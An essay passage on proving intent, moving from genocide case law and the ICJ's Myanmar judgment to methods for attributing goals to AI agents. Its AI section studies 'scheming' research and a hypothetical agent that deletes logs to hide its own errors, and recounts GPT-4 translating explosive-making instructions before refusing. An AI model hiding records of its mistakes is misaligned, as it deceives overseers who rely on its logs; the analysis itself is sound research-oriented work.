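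In December 2008 the trial judges acquitted all four men of conspiracy. They accepted that the preparations could be signs of a plan to commit genocide, especially because the targeted killings followed so quickly. But the preparations were also consistent with a struggle for power and with the war against the mainly Tutsi rebels. A government that expects to fight may arm civilians and list suspected enemy sympathisers, and its officers can later use those civilians and lists for genocide.

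The judges nevertheless convicted Bagosora and two of the others of genocide for crimes committed after 6 April. These findings are compatible because a person can form genocidal intent on the day of a massacre, without any earlier agreement. If a prior plan were an element of genocide, the prosecution's failure to prove the conspiracy might have defeated the genocide charge too. In 2011 appeal judges reduced Bagosora's life sentence to 35 years but left him guilty of genocide.

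The judges decided only what the evidence proved about four defendants, and said that new information or later trials might yet show a conspiracy. The acquittal therefore does not support the claim that nobody planned the Rwandan genocide, though people who deny the planning sometimes cite it. Rwanda's wartime prime minister, Jean Kambanda, had already pleaded guilty in 1998 to conspiracy to commit genocide.

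### People with different intentions

Even if judges are sure that an operation was genocidal, the people who took part may have wanted different things. A general may want a group destroyed, his deputy may want promotion, and the soldiers may be following orders or looting. Courts need a way to decide what each person is responsible for.

The ICTY did this partly through joint criminal enterprise, the rule of shared liability that it developed in Duško Tadić's 1999 appeal. The doctrine has three forms.

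| Form | What the accused must have wanted or known | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Shared the intent to commit the crime | Officers divide up the work of a massacre |
| Systemic | Knew of a system of abuse and intended to further it | Staff run a camp where guards routinely torture prisoners |
| Extended | Joined a different criminal plan, foresaw that the further crime might follow, and willingly took that risk | Officials plan to expel a village, and soldiers kill some of its people |

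In a genocide case under the basic form of joint criminal enterprise, each member must intend to destroy the protected group, and the prosecution must prove that intent for each defendant. The court doesn't have to attribute a mind to the enterprise itself. The extended form is much more controversial because it allows a genocide conviction without proof that the defendant wanted the protected group destroyed.

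According to SENSE, Radoslav Brđanin's trial judges dismissed the genocide charge under the extended form in November 2003 but let it proceed under the other two forms. The Appeals Chamber reversed the dismissal in March 2004, reasoning that the doctrine determines how someone is liable for another person's crime and does not change what the crime requires. Somebody must still have committed genocide with the necessary intent. The trial judges' objection still has force, because a man who foresaw a genocide and accepted the risk is convicted of the same crime as a man who wanted it.

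In Brđanin's final appeal in 2007, the judges held that soldiers who carry out the killings do not have to belong to the enterprise, as long as a member used them to carry out the common purpose. Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* describes a case where this could matter. Leaders who want to destroy a group may steer their troops towards indiscriminate attacks, while the troops act only with extreme indifference to human life. Interviewing every soldier might then produce no evidence of genocidal intent, because the intent was in the leaders' choice of orders.

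Inferring one participant's intent from a campaign is riskier than the reverse. Georges Rutaganda, a leader of Rwanda's Interahamwe militia, argued on appeal that the ICTR trial judges had wrongly inferred his intent from the general context of other people's acts. The Appeals Chamber upheld his genocide conviction, although his objection resembled the warning in the Bagilishema judgment.

### How a state can have intent

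When the defendant is a state, judges have to decide whether both the acts and the intent can be attributed to it. International law treats the acts of a state's organs, including its army, as acts of the state, even when officials disobey their instructions. It also attributes to the state the acts of people under its direction or control.

The ICJ's 2007 Bosnia judgment shows why the two questions need separate answers. The court held that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica because it found that the Bosnian Serb army was not an organ of Serbia and had not acted under Serbia's direction or effective control in the massacre.

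The most direct way to establish a state's intent is to find an official who had that intent. If a colonel commits genocide while acting in his official capacity, his state is responsible, and it should not matter whether the president shared his aim. In 2005 a United Nations commission on Darfur concluded that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide, but that individual officials might have acted with genocidal intent. Under the ordinary rules of attribution, one such official could have been enough to make Sudan responsible.

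Courts have more often looked for intent among the people in charge. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, both states agreed that judges should look for it first in the state's policy, but accepted that governments seldom state such a policy openly. Senior officers' decisions are good evidence of the policy because those officers allocate troops and can stop an operation. A private's hatred may explain a murder he commits, but not the army's decision to send his battalion to the next village.

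If judges cannot tell what any senior officer wanted, they can infer intent from the pattern of conduct of forces whose acts are attributable to the state. The ICJ asks whether an intent to destroy is the only reasonable explanation for what those forces did together. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the court's 2026 finding that Myanmar had breached Article III(a) of the Genocide Convention, the provision on genocide itself. The finding was against the state and did not depend on convicting any general.

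### An intention that nobody held

The main objection to this approach is that judges may attribute to a state an aim that nobody had. They can add up what dozens of units did, observe that the total looks like an attempt to destroy a group, and attribute that aim to the state without identifying anyone who had it.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown how a group that decides by majority can reach conclusions that its members do not hold. Suppose that a war council of three ministers votes separately on closing a region's border, stopping food shipments and expelling aid agencies:

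| | Close the border | Stop food shipments | Expel aid agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First minister | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second minister | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third minister | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Together the three orders trap and starve the population. Yet the first minister wanted aid agencies to feed people, the second wanted people to be able to leave, and the third wanted food shipments to continue. A judge who saw only the orders could easily conclude that the council meant to destroy the population. Investigators may face a similar problem when many AI agents cause harm together.

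The best reply is that someone can have had the intent even if the court cannot identify them. In Krstić's appeal, the ICTY held that judges can find that a genocide took place even if they cannot say precisely which individuals had the intent. Police can likewise be sure that someone poisoned a well before they have a suspect. On this view, a pattern of violence is evidence that actual people directed it with the aim of destroying the group, so the court does not have to attribute the intent to a collective mind.

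List and Pettit's own view supports a bolder reply. They argue that a well-organised group can itself be an agent, with aims that do not simply reduce to those of its members. A state has procedures for adopting aims, assigning people to pursue them and correcting those who deviate. If its institutions keep working towards a group's destruction as ministers come and go, it may be artificial to attribute the intention to any one minister.

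Fairness to the accused also matters less here, because a finding against a state does not send anyone to prison. Opinio Juris notes that Judge Giorgio Gaja pointed out in the Croatia case that criminal tribunals can define genocide narrowly because they can convict the accused of other crimes that are easier to prove. The ICJ had no such alternative in the Myanmar case, because its jurisdiction came from the Genocide Convention alone. But a lack of other charges is a poor reason to find intent on weaker evidence.

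The reply from Krstić's appeal is the safest because it still requires that a real person had the intent. It does not resolve the case of the war council, where a pattern could arise without anyone intending it. Judges would need to look at what the ministers did after they received reports of starvation. If they reopened the border or let the aid agencies back in, the deaths were probably not their aim. If they read the reports and renewed all three orders month after month, their original votes would no longer be much of a defence.

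## How the Myanmar judgment tested other explanations

The International Court of Justice had no document showing that Myanmar's leaders meant to destroy the Rohingya, so the judges had to infer the purpose of the 2017 operations from all the circumstances, as Green explains in *Genocide, in all the circumstances* (2026). According to the IIMM, The Gambia called three witnesses and one expert at the January 2026 hearings, and Myanmar called one witness.

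In its judgment, the International Court of Justice first decided what had happened (paragraphs 132–282). It later collected the factors that suggested an intent to destroy (390–437), and only then asked whether something else could explain Myanmar's conduct (444–468).

### What the judges accepted as proved

The judges held that the more serious an allegation is, the surer they must be, and kept the "fully conclusive" standard from the ICJ's earlier genocide cases (80). The international lawyer Marko Milanovic thinks this standard is, for practical purposes, the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, a two-part essay in EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

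Two United Nations bodies had investigated the violence, and the judges had to decide how far to trust each (97–120). The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar had reported what it had "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard of proof than the ICJ's. The judges were therefore cautious about its findings, but they considered its methods rigorous and its reports generally more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. They gave considerable weight to the reports of the IIMM, which had worked to the criminal standard.

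A court that demands near certainty can still rely on investigators who applied a lower standard. Investigators can interview survivors with great care while claiming no more than their mandate requires. Judges can then accept what the survivors described and draw their own conclusions about intent.

The main findings about scale were:

- Myanmar's forces killed at least 10,000 people (253).
- More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017 (262).
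- About 392 villages were partly or wholly in ruins (272).
- Soldiers and others raped 1,834 women and girls, according to evidence that the court credited, as Klasfeld reports in *The Rewind* (2026).

The judges found that Myanmar's forces had committed three of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. As evidence of the third, deHahn reports, they cited official restrictions and the killing of infants, some of whom the attackers had taken from their mothers' laps and thrown into a river.

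The Gambia failed to prove a fourth act, the imposition of living conditions designed to destroy the group. The judges were not satisfied that the conditions could have physically destroyed a substantial part of the Rohingya (338, 344–356).

The Court repeated that forcing people from their homes is not in itself genocide, but held that it can cause serious mental harm, depending on circumstances such as the loss of relatives, a dangerous flight and years without being able to return (325–328). According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026), the six dissenters questioned whether the evidence showed severe enough harm. They warned against confusing the suffering that displacement causes with the acts that make up genocide. Their warning also bears on intent, because the majority used the same displacement as evidence of what Myanmar wanted.

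### How the factors entered the inference

The judges sorted the evidence of intent into four groups. The first was the general context (398–409), which included discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and the displacement itself. Myanmar had restricted the Rohingya's citizenship, marriages and births. The judges also examined statements by Min Aung Hlaing and posts by a network of military accounts on Facebook. They found that Myanmar had portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat", which helped create a climate in which people could target the group for destruction.

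This history makes it hard to believe that the army was only reacting to a rebel attack. It is much weaker evidence that the aim was to destroy the group rather than expel it, since a government that denies people citizenship and calls them a threat may only want them to leave.

The second group concerned the choice of targets (410–415). Soldiers destroyed Rohingya villages and left non-Rohingya areas in the same places untouched. The judges found that this was followed by "a deliberate, organized process of destroying Rohingya villages and farmland". The authorities put up permanent structures there, including bases for the security forces, and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle on the land. This is good evidence of planning and suggests that nobody in charge expected the Rohingya to come back, but a government that only wanted the land would have done the same.

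The third group was sexual violence and attacks on children, acts that "violate the foundations" of the Rohingya as a group (416–422). The judges wrote that the sexual violence had "degraded the victims and their communities to an extreme degree". Rape can damage a group's ability to continue by breaking up families and leaving survivors unable or unwilling to have children. But it also terrifies people into leaving, and Bosnian Serb forces committed it widely in towns where the Yugoslav tribunal found only a plan to expel people.

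The judges thought it difficult to explain the attacks on children "on any basis other than their membership in the protected group". That reasoning shows that the attackers chose the children because they were Rohingya, but they would also have done so in a campaign of persecution or expulsion. The killing of infants is stronger evidence of an aim to destroy the group, because infants cannot fight and an army does not need to kill them to make their parents flee.

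The fourth group concerned the scale of the violence and how systematic it was (423–437). According to *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (Amos, 2026), the judges found that the army had executed men and boys en masse, burned bodies and razed the killing sites. The executions resemble those at Srebrenica, where the killing of captured men was the best evidence of intent.

The judges wrote more paragraphs about scale than about any other factor, perhaps because the numbers make The Gambia's case harder to prove. The forces killed about 1.2% of the Rohingya in Myanmar, whereas at Srebrenica the army killed well over a tenth of the people in the enclave. A low proportion of deaths does not rule out genocide, but it makes it more important to know why so many people survived.

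### Several intentions at once

Before turning to other explanations, the judges clarified that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but need not be the only intent (438–443). The Gambia's counsel, Philippe Sands, had made this argument at the hearings, as reported in The National's *Rohingya targeted for destruction Myanmar genocide case opens at UN's highest court* (2026). He accepted that a counter-terrorism motive could have been behind some of Myanmar's actions, but said that genocidal intent had also existed during the same operations and had prevailed.

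According to Klamberg, all the judges, including the dissenters, accepted that several intentions can coexist, but they disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. In the first part of his EJIL: Talk! essay, Milanovic calls the earlier confusion over coexisting intentions "frankly astonishing".

Klamberg proposes that courts ask whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation would exclude genocidal intent. The explanation that the army wanted to drive the Rohingya out does not exclude it, because the army could have wanted to drive out some and kill the rest. Myanmar would win if the evidence could still reasonably be read to show that the army wanted to drive them out and did not want to destroy them, since that would exclude genocidal intent.

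The second question can mislead a careless judge because almost any aim, including winning a war, taking land or pleasing voters, is compatible with genocidal intent. Showing that the army could have had both aims would not prove that it did, so The Gambia still needed evidence that would be unlikely if the army had only a non-genocidal aim.

### Counter-insurgency

Ko Ko Hlaing, a minister in the president's office, told the court that insurgent attacks prompted the operations. He said "clearance operations" was a military term for counter-insurgency or counter-terrorism, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar tells ICJ Rohingya genocide claims 'unsubstantiated'*. An army that is only fighting rebels should do most of its killing in combat and focus on places where it thinks there are fighters.

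The Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), an insurgent group, had attacked police and army posts and killed about a dozen members of the security forces. The majority accepted this, but found that many features of the army's response were "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations" (453).

The identity of the victims is the best reason to agree. According to Milanovic, the vast majority of those killed were already in the army's power, so they were not civilians hit by mistake during an attack on a defended position. Some victims were infants, and others were running away. Counter-insurgency might explain why the army entered a village, but not what soldiers did to people they had already captured.

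The majority also clarified that a killing can be one of the acts of genocide even if the laws of war allowed it, although an army's compliance with those laws may still be relevant to its intent (296–305). This made little difference in Myanmar's case because so many of the victims in Rakhine were captives. EJIL: Talk!'s *Awful but Lawful* (2026) predicts that it will matter more in South Africa's case against Israel, which has cited its compliance with the laws of war in its defence.

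### Forced displacement

The six dissenters thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the violence (joint dissent, paragraphs 1, 2 and 94).

If the army only wanted the Rohingya gone, it would be expected to terrorise them, burn their homes, leave them a way out and give their land to others. Much of this happened. For every person the army killed, about 70 fled to Bangladesh. Bosnian Serb forces expelled about three people for each one they killed at Srebrenica, and nearly eight around Prijedor, where the Yugoslav tribunal did not find genocide. On this measure, Rakhine looks far more like expulsion than either Bosnian case.

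Myanmar had made a similar point with historical comparisons in a 2019 speech, printed in The Business Standard's *Full submission of Myanmar at UN court*. About a million people were displaced in Kosovo in 1999, and the Serb population fled Croatia in 1995, but international courts treated neither exodus as genocide. These examples show that mass flight is not enough to prove genocide, which the majority accepted. They do less to explain what happened in Rakhine. Before the 1995 operation, Croatia's president told his generals that civilians should have a way out. By contrast, the ICJ found that Myanmar's forces "systematically shot at Rohingya as they were fleeing", and that a significant number of people were killed, raped or otherwise attacked on the way to Bangladesh.

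Green argues that even a policy of expulsion could not explain either the attacks on people who were fleeing or the replacement of their villages. He is right about the attacks, but new buildings and settlers are what one would expect after an expulsion.

The Gambia's expert, Michael Newton, also rejected the label of ethnic cleansing. According to BNI's *Expert testifies at ICJ that Myanmar military actions demonstrate Genocidal Intent*, he told the judges that the campaigns of 2016 and 2017 reflected genocidal intent. Newton specialises in military operations and counter-terrorism, expertise that helps in judging whether the army was acting as if it were fighting rebels but is less useful for deciding whether soldiers wanted to kill villagers or drive them out.

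The ratio of 70 to 1 is good evidence that the army aimed to displace people only if it could have killed many more and chose not to. The judges who acquitted Radoslav Brđanin of genocide relied on that kind of reasoning. In Rakhine, soldiers were shooting at people as they ran. If many survived only because they got away, their survival is weak evidence of what the army wanted. But soldiers can also fire at a crowd to keep it moving, which would fit an expulsion.

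### Collective punishment

Collective punishment means making a whole community suffer for what some of its members did. An army with this aim would strike soon after a rebel attack, hurt people who had no part in it, and be deliberately cruel so that survivors would remember. The army would have little reason to spare captives or people trying to escape.

The clearance operations followed the ARSA attacks of August 2017, and revenge could explain the executions, the rapes and the shooting of people in flight. These are some of the facts that are hardest to reconcile with displacement. Revenge is a worse explanation for what came before and after. Myanmar had already restricted Rohingya marriages and births, and it later built on the ruins of villages and brought in new residents, which punishment does not require.

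The table gives a rough assessment of how well each explanation fits the main findings. Each column assumes that the army had only the aim named at the top. The entries are not findings of the court.

| Finding | Counter-insurgency | Displacement | Punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executions of captives | Surprising | Somewhat surprising | Expected |
| Shooting at people in flight | Somewhat surprising | Surprising | Expected |
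| Killing of infants | Very surprising | Surprising | Somewhat surprising |
| More than 700,000 people escaping | Somewhat surprising | Expected | Somewhat surprising |
| Settlers and new bases on the land | Surprising | Expected | Surprising |

No single explanation fits all the evidence, but displacement and punishment each explain most of what the other doesn't. A judge could reject displacement alone because soldiers shot at people who were leaving, and punishment alone because the state resettled the land. The judge would still have to address the possibility that the army wanted both to punish the Rohingya and to drive them out. An argument against genocide can rely on several coexisting aims, just as an argument for it can.

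The killing of infants is the best evidence against this combined explanation, especially alongside the official attempts to limit births. However, soldiers taking revenge do sometimes kill children, and a government can restrict births to shrink a minority without wanting to destroy it. The majority's conclusion is probably the better reading of the evidence as a whole, but six experienced judges disagreed, which makes it harder to say that no reasonable judge could.

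That disagreement does not by itself defeat the finding. If one dissenter's doubt were enough to make an alternative explanation reasonable, a court applying this test could make such a finding only unanimously. Each judge must decide which explanations are reasonable, and the majority's view settles the case.

### The votes

The judges voted separately on each of The Gambia's main claims, as *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* sets out.

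| Claim | Result | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myanmar committed genocide | Upheld | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to prevent genocide | Upheld | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to punish those responsible | Upheld | 11 to 4 |
| It failed to pass the laws that the Convention requires | Upheld | 14 to 1 |
| It directly and publicly incited genocide | Rejected | 14 to 1 |

Julia Sebutinde, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress dissented on the first claim. A state with no judge of its nationality on the court may choose a judge for its case. Myanmar had chosen Kress, and The Gambia had chosen Navi Pillay, who voted with the majority. Without these two, the vote would have been 8 to 5.

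At least two of the six dissenters must have agreed that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible. Their position may be consistent, since a state may have a duty to investigate a serious allegation of genocide before anyone has proved it.

The incitement claim failed even though the majority had used hate speech as evidence of intent. Calling a minority subhuman can reveal hostility and make violence easier without directly calling for the group's destruction. For the same reason, the hate speech could only add support to an inference of intent that rested mainly on what the army did.

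The court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to return or replace their property, and to pay compensation where that is not enough. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done.

### Whether the court changed its approach

The dissenters accused the majority of keeping the ICJ's strict test in name while undermining it in practice. Milanovic thinks there is some truth in this. In his view, the majority kept the same standard of proof and inference test. It also used essentially the same definition of genocidal intent as in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, though it interpreted that definition a little more loosely. He sees a clear departure only on the duty to prevent genocide, but he considers the majority's assessment of the evidence "substantially more flexible" than in the past.

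Milanovic counts something as a change only if it departs from an earlier position and could affect the outcome of a case. More flexible weighing of evidence could affect outcomes. If judges once required each alternative explanation to be clearly impossible and now ask whether it fits the facts well, some applicants who would have lost before will win, even though the wording of the test is the same.

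Theilen (2026) points out in *Kontext Als Absicht* that in *Croatia v. Serbia*, the ICJ declined to discuss how the conflict had come about. But in the Myanmar case, the court used decades of discrimination as part of the general context for inferring intent. Theilen concludes that the court mostly followed its earlier interpretation of the Convention but shifted the emphasis, making the overall picture somewhat different.

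The judges had also changed. Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Sebutinde were the only members of the 2026 bench who had decided the Croatian case, and all four dissented. This suggests that the new judges applied the old wording differently. But four judges are a small sample, and the facts also differed. The ICJ found no evidence in Croatia of an effort to kill people trying to leave, comparable to the attacks in Rakhine.

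Milanovic thinks the majority's approach is legitimate on the whole, though he leaves open whether he would have done the same. He says there are many arguments for and against flexibility, and that how persuasive they seem depends partly on a judge's underlying values. A strict court will miss some genocides, especially where the perpetrators were careful about what they wrote down, while a more flexible court will sometimes find genocide where there was another terrible crime.

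Cohen and Shany worry about the second kind of mistake. They argue that the new approach blurs the line between genocide, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, without necessarily making the Genocide Convention more protective.

They are right if later courts rely only on the majority's four groups of factors, because most of those factors were also present in the Bosnian municipalities in 1992, where the Yugoslav tribunal did not find genocide.

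However, the majority did not rely on the factors alone. The judges also refused to treat displacement as genocide in itself, rejected the claim about living conditions, and examined other explanations separately. Whether later courts maintain this distinction depends on how seriously they examine other explanations. Klamberg's two questions would help if judges asked them about combinations of lesser aims as well as about each aim alone.

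## What it means for an AI system to act for a goal

The Genocide Convention specifies the purpose that The Gambia had to prove in the Myanmar case, so the judges all knew what was required even though they disagreed about the evidence. Someone investigating an AI agent has no such text. If the agent deleted a file, the investigator has to decide what it would mean for a computer program to have done so "in order to" hide a mistake.

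Researchers who skip this step risk seeing intentions where there are none. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to test whether apes could master language. In their view, the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. A transcript in which a model writes about hiding evidence of its actions is only an anecdote until someone works out what else the model would do if it had that aim.

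### The intentional stance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as the view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, can predict many of its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. Tracing the program's calculations would also work but would take far too long. By contrast, assuming that a falling rock is trying to reach the ground adds nothing to what the law of gravity already predicts.

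To attribute a goal to an AI system, an investigator has to show that the goal predicts the system's behavior better than rival explanations do. Suppose an agent made errors in each of its last fifty jobs and deleted the log each time. It may delete logs only to hide errors, or it may delete them whenever it finishes a job. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, and their predictions differ only for a job without errors, where the agent would keep the log under the first explanation and delete it under the second.

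### What the agent would otherwise have done

A goal is also different from a side effect, even one the agent could easily foresee. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) separates the two by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of an action if they would not have taken that action had it made no difference to the outcome.

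*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this idea and applies it to AI systems. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

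In simplified form, the condition is:

**EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O fixed as a would have made it)**

Here a is the action the agent chose, b is an alternative, and O is an outcome or a set of outcomes. EU is expected utility, the value of the results to the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. If the condition holds, b becomes at least as good as a once O is assured, so O was the agent's reason for choosing a. O must also be the smallest set that makes this true, which excludes side effects.

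Suppose an agent is finishing a job on a nearly full disk. Its log takes up a lot of space and records an error the agent made. The agent can keep the log or delete it, and deleting it takes 1 unit of effort. If the agent values free space at 10 and does not care about the error, deleting the log is worth 9 and keeping it is worth 0. With a bigger disk, the agent would have the space anyway, so keeping the log would be worth 10 and the agent would have no reason to delete it. If the disk were still nearly full but the log did not record the error, keeping the log would still be worth 0 and the agent would still delete it. The agent therefore intended to free space, and losing the record of the error was a side effect.

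An agent's intent is harder to infer when it values free space and a hidden error at 5 each. Deleting the log is again worth 9. If either outcome is assured, keeping the log is worth only 5, so the agent still deletes it, and an investigator who assures one outcome at a time will wrongly conclude that it intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead and either death would be reason enough. They solve the problem by assuring both outcomes together. Keeping the log is then worth 10, so the agent would no longer delete it, which shows that it intended both outcomes.

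The table shows what agents with different motives would do with the log after each change.

| What drives the agent | Bigger disk | Error removed from log | Both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving space | Keeps it | Deletes it | Keeps it |
| Hiding the error | Deletes it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Both, either enough alone | Deletes it | Deletes it | Keeps it |
| Both, neither enough alone | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
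| A habit of deleting logs | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it |

After the first two changes, an agent with two sufficient motives behaves the same as one that is only following a habit. The investigator has to make both changes at once to tell them apart.

The answer also depends on how the investigator divides up the events. The space-saving agent had to remove the log to free the space, so it intended the log to be gone. If the investigator treats "the log is gone" and "the record of the error is gone" as one event, the definition implies that the agent meant to destroy the record. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in a puzzle where a bystander diverts a runaway trolley towards a man whose body will stop it before it hits five others. The bystander intended only to hit the man if the model treats the collision and his death as separate events, but intended to kill him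 if it treats them as one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

### Testing intention from behaviour

In the log example, the agent's values were given, but nobody can look up a real model's values. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does.

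They illustrate it with earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent reached the coin reliably, but when they put a coin in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level as before. Getting the coin was therefore not enough of a reason for what the agent did. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. On the original levels, both agents would have seemed to be after the coin.

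The test also works on some conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. The model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user medical attention.

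Another exchange shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Under either reading, the added sentence did more than assure an outcome. A test of the log-deleting agent could fail in the same way, because an agent that noticed someone had edited its log might keep the file as evidence of tampering.

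The behavioural test is guaranteed to agree with the definition based on beliefs and values only if the agent makes the best choice however its environment changes, and switches actions only when it gains by switching. Language models do not meet that standard, and small changes in wording can alter their answers, so one changed answer is weak evidence of intention. The evidence is stronger if the change appears across many wordings and if irrelevant additions of similar length do not change the answer.

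### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

An AI agent that passes this test for an outcome has something close to what criminal lawyers call purpose. The law also recognises weaker states of mind, which the test leaves out. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on legal sources, including the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have adapted. The table applies three of its categories to an agent whose deletion of the log hid an error.

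| State of mind | What the Code requires | What would count as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The agent keeps the log once the error is hidden anyway |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Before deleting, the agent had worked out that the log was the only record of the error |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent had noticed signs that someone might need the log, and deleted it without checking |

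The category of knowledge matters because counterfactual definitions of intent can be too narrow. Ashton uses a standard legal example in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on it. He does not want to kill the passengers and would plant the bomb even if they were certain to survive, so under the counterfactual definitions he does not intend their deaths. English law can still treat him as intending them, because he knows they are virtually certain to die if his plan works. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds it to the formal definitions.

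If a bomb has only a small chance of exploding, deaths are not practically certain when the bomber plants it. Ashton therefore also asks whether the deaths would be practically certain if the bomber got what he wanted. They would be, so he still has oblique intent towards them. An AI agent that tries an exploit with little chance of success could likewise have oblique intent towards damage that would almost certainly follow if the exploit worked.

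Ashton's proposal also goes too far in treating a foreseeable result as directly intended if the agent could have chosen an action less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this as what courts do when they cannot directly observe a defendant's state of mind. But the agent that only wanted disk space would then count as directly intending to hide its error, because it could foresee that the record of the error would disappear and could have kept the log. This removes the distinction between purpose and knowledge. Radislav Krstić could also have refused to let his corps contribute to the killings at Srebrenica, but the Yugoslav tribunal did not infer genocidal intent from his failure to refuse.

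Recklessness depends on both the agent's state of mind and an outside standard. The Model Penal Code compares the accused with a law-abiding person in the same situation, and Ashton notes that it is an open question which standard an algorithm should meet. A careful human engineer is a reasonable starting point, but many AI agents work faster and see more of a system than any engineer could. Anthropic's use of "reckless" does not require awareness of the risk, so a finding of recklessness in that sense may be closer to what lawyers call negligence.

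Investigators can examine a program directly, so awareness should in principle be easier to prove for software than for people. Ashton points out, however, that some learning algorithms never explicitly predict what their actions will cause. These algorithms can behave as if they foresaw a result even though they contain no forecast for an investigator to find.

### Scoring a candidate goal

Dennett's idea can also yield a number. MacDermott and colleagues define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision, the formula is:

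**MEG = max over q of E[log q(D | S) − log(1/n)]**

S is the situation, D is the action the system takes, and n is the number of actions available. Each q is a prediction of how a system with the goal would act at a particular level of skill. The prediction is as random as that level of skill allows ("maximum entropy"), which avoids any other assumptions about the system. E is the average over what the system actually does, and "max over q" means using the level of skill that predicts it best. For a series of decisions, the terms are added.

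In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms:

- average score of the goal-based prediction: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- score of a random guess between two moves: log 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

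These scores are closely related to likelihood ratios. A score of 0.19 means each move is, on average, about 1.2 times as probable if the mouse is pursuing the cheese with that level of skill as it is if the mouse is moving at random. One move is weak evidence, but over 20 separate trials the ratio would typically reach nearly 50.

However, a high MEG score rules out only random behaviour, which is seldom the rival explanation that matters. Nobody in the Myanmar case thought the soldiers were acting at random. An AI investigator likewise needs to compare a suspected goal with habit, error or imitation, which a high score does not rule out because they can also produce very regular behaviour.

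The score also depends on which goals the investigator tests. Suppose that over many jobs the disk is full half the time and, independently, the log contains an error half the time. An agent deletes the log exactly when it contains an error. The agent scores 0 against the goal of deleting logs only when the disk is full, because the state of the disk does not help predict what the agent will do, but it scores 0.69 against the goal of hiding errors. An investigator who tested only the first goal would find no evidence that the agent was acting for a goal. If errors and full disks always occurred together, the agent would score 0.69 against both goals, and the scores would not distinguish them.

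MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a system may be goal-directed even when evidence of this is lacking. A high score can also mislead. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation scores perfectly for the "goal" of doing exactly what it did, so they see little use in measuring a language model against the text it produces. The calculation also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, so a transcript alone is not enough.

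*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems with this definition and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The observer does choose the candidate goals and the outcomes to record. But once those choices are public, other people can check which goal better predicts the agent's next actions and add a goal that the first investigator missed. These checks don't measure the agent's goals objectively, but they are often enough to reject a bad explanation.

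### Measurements of language models

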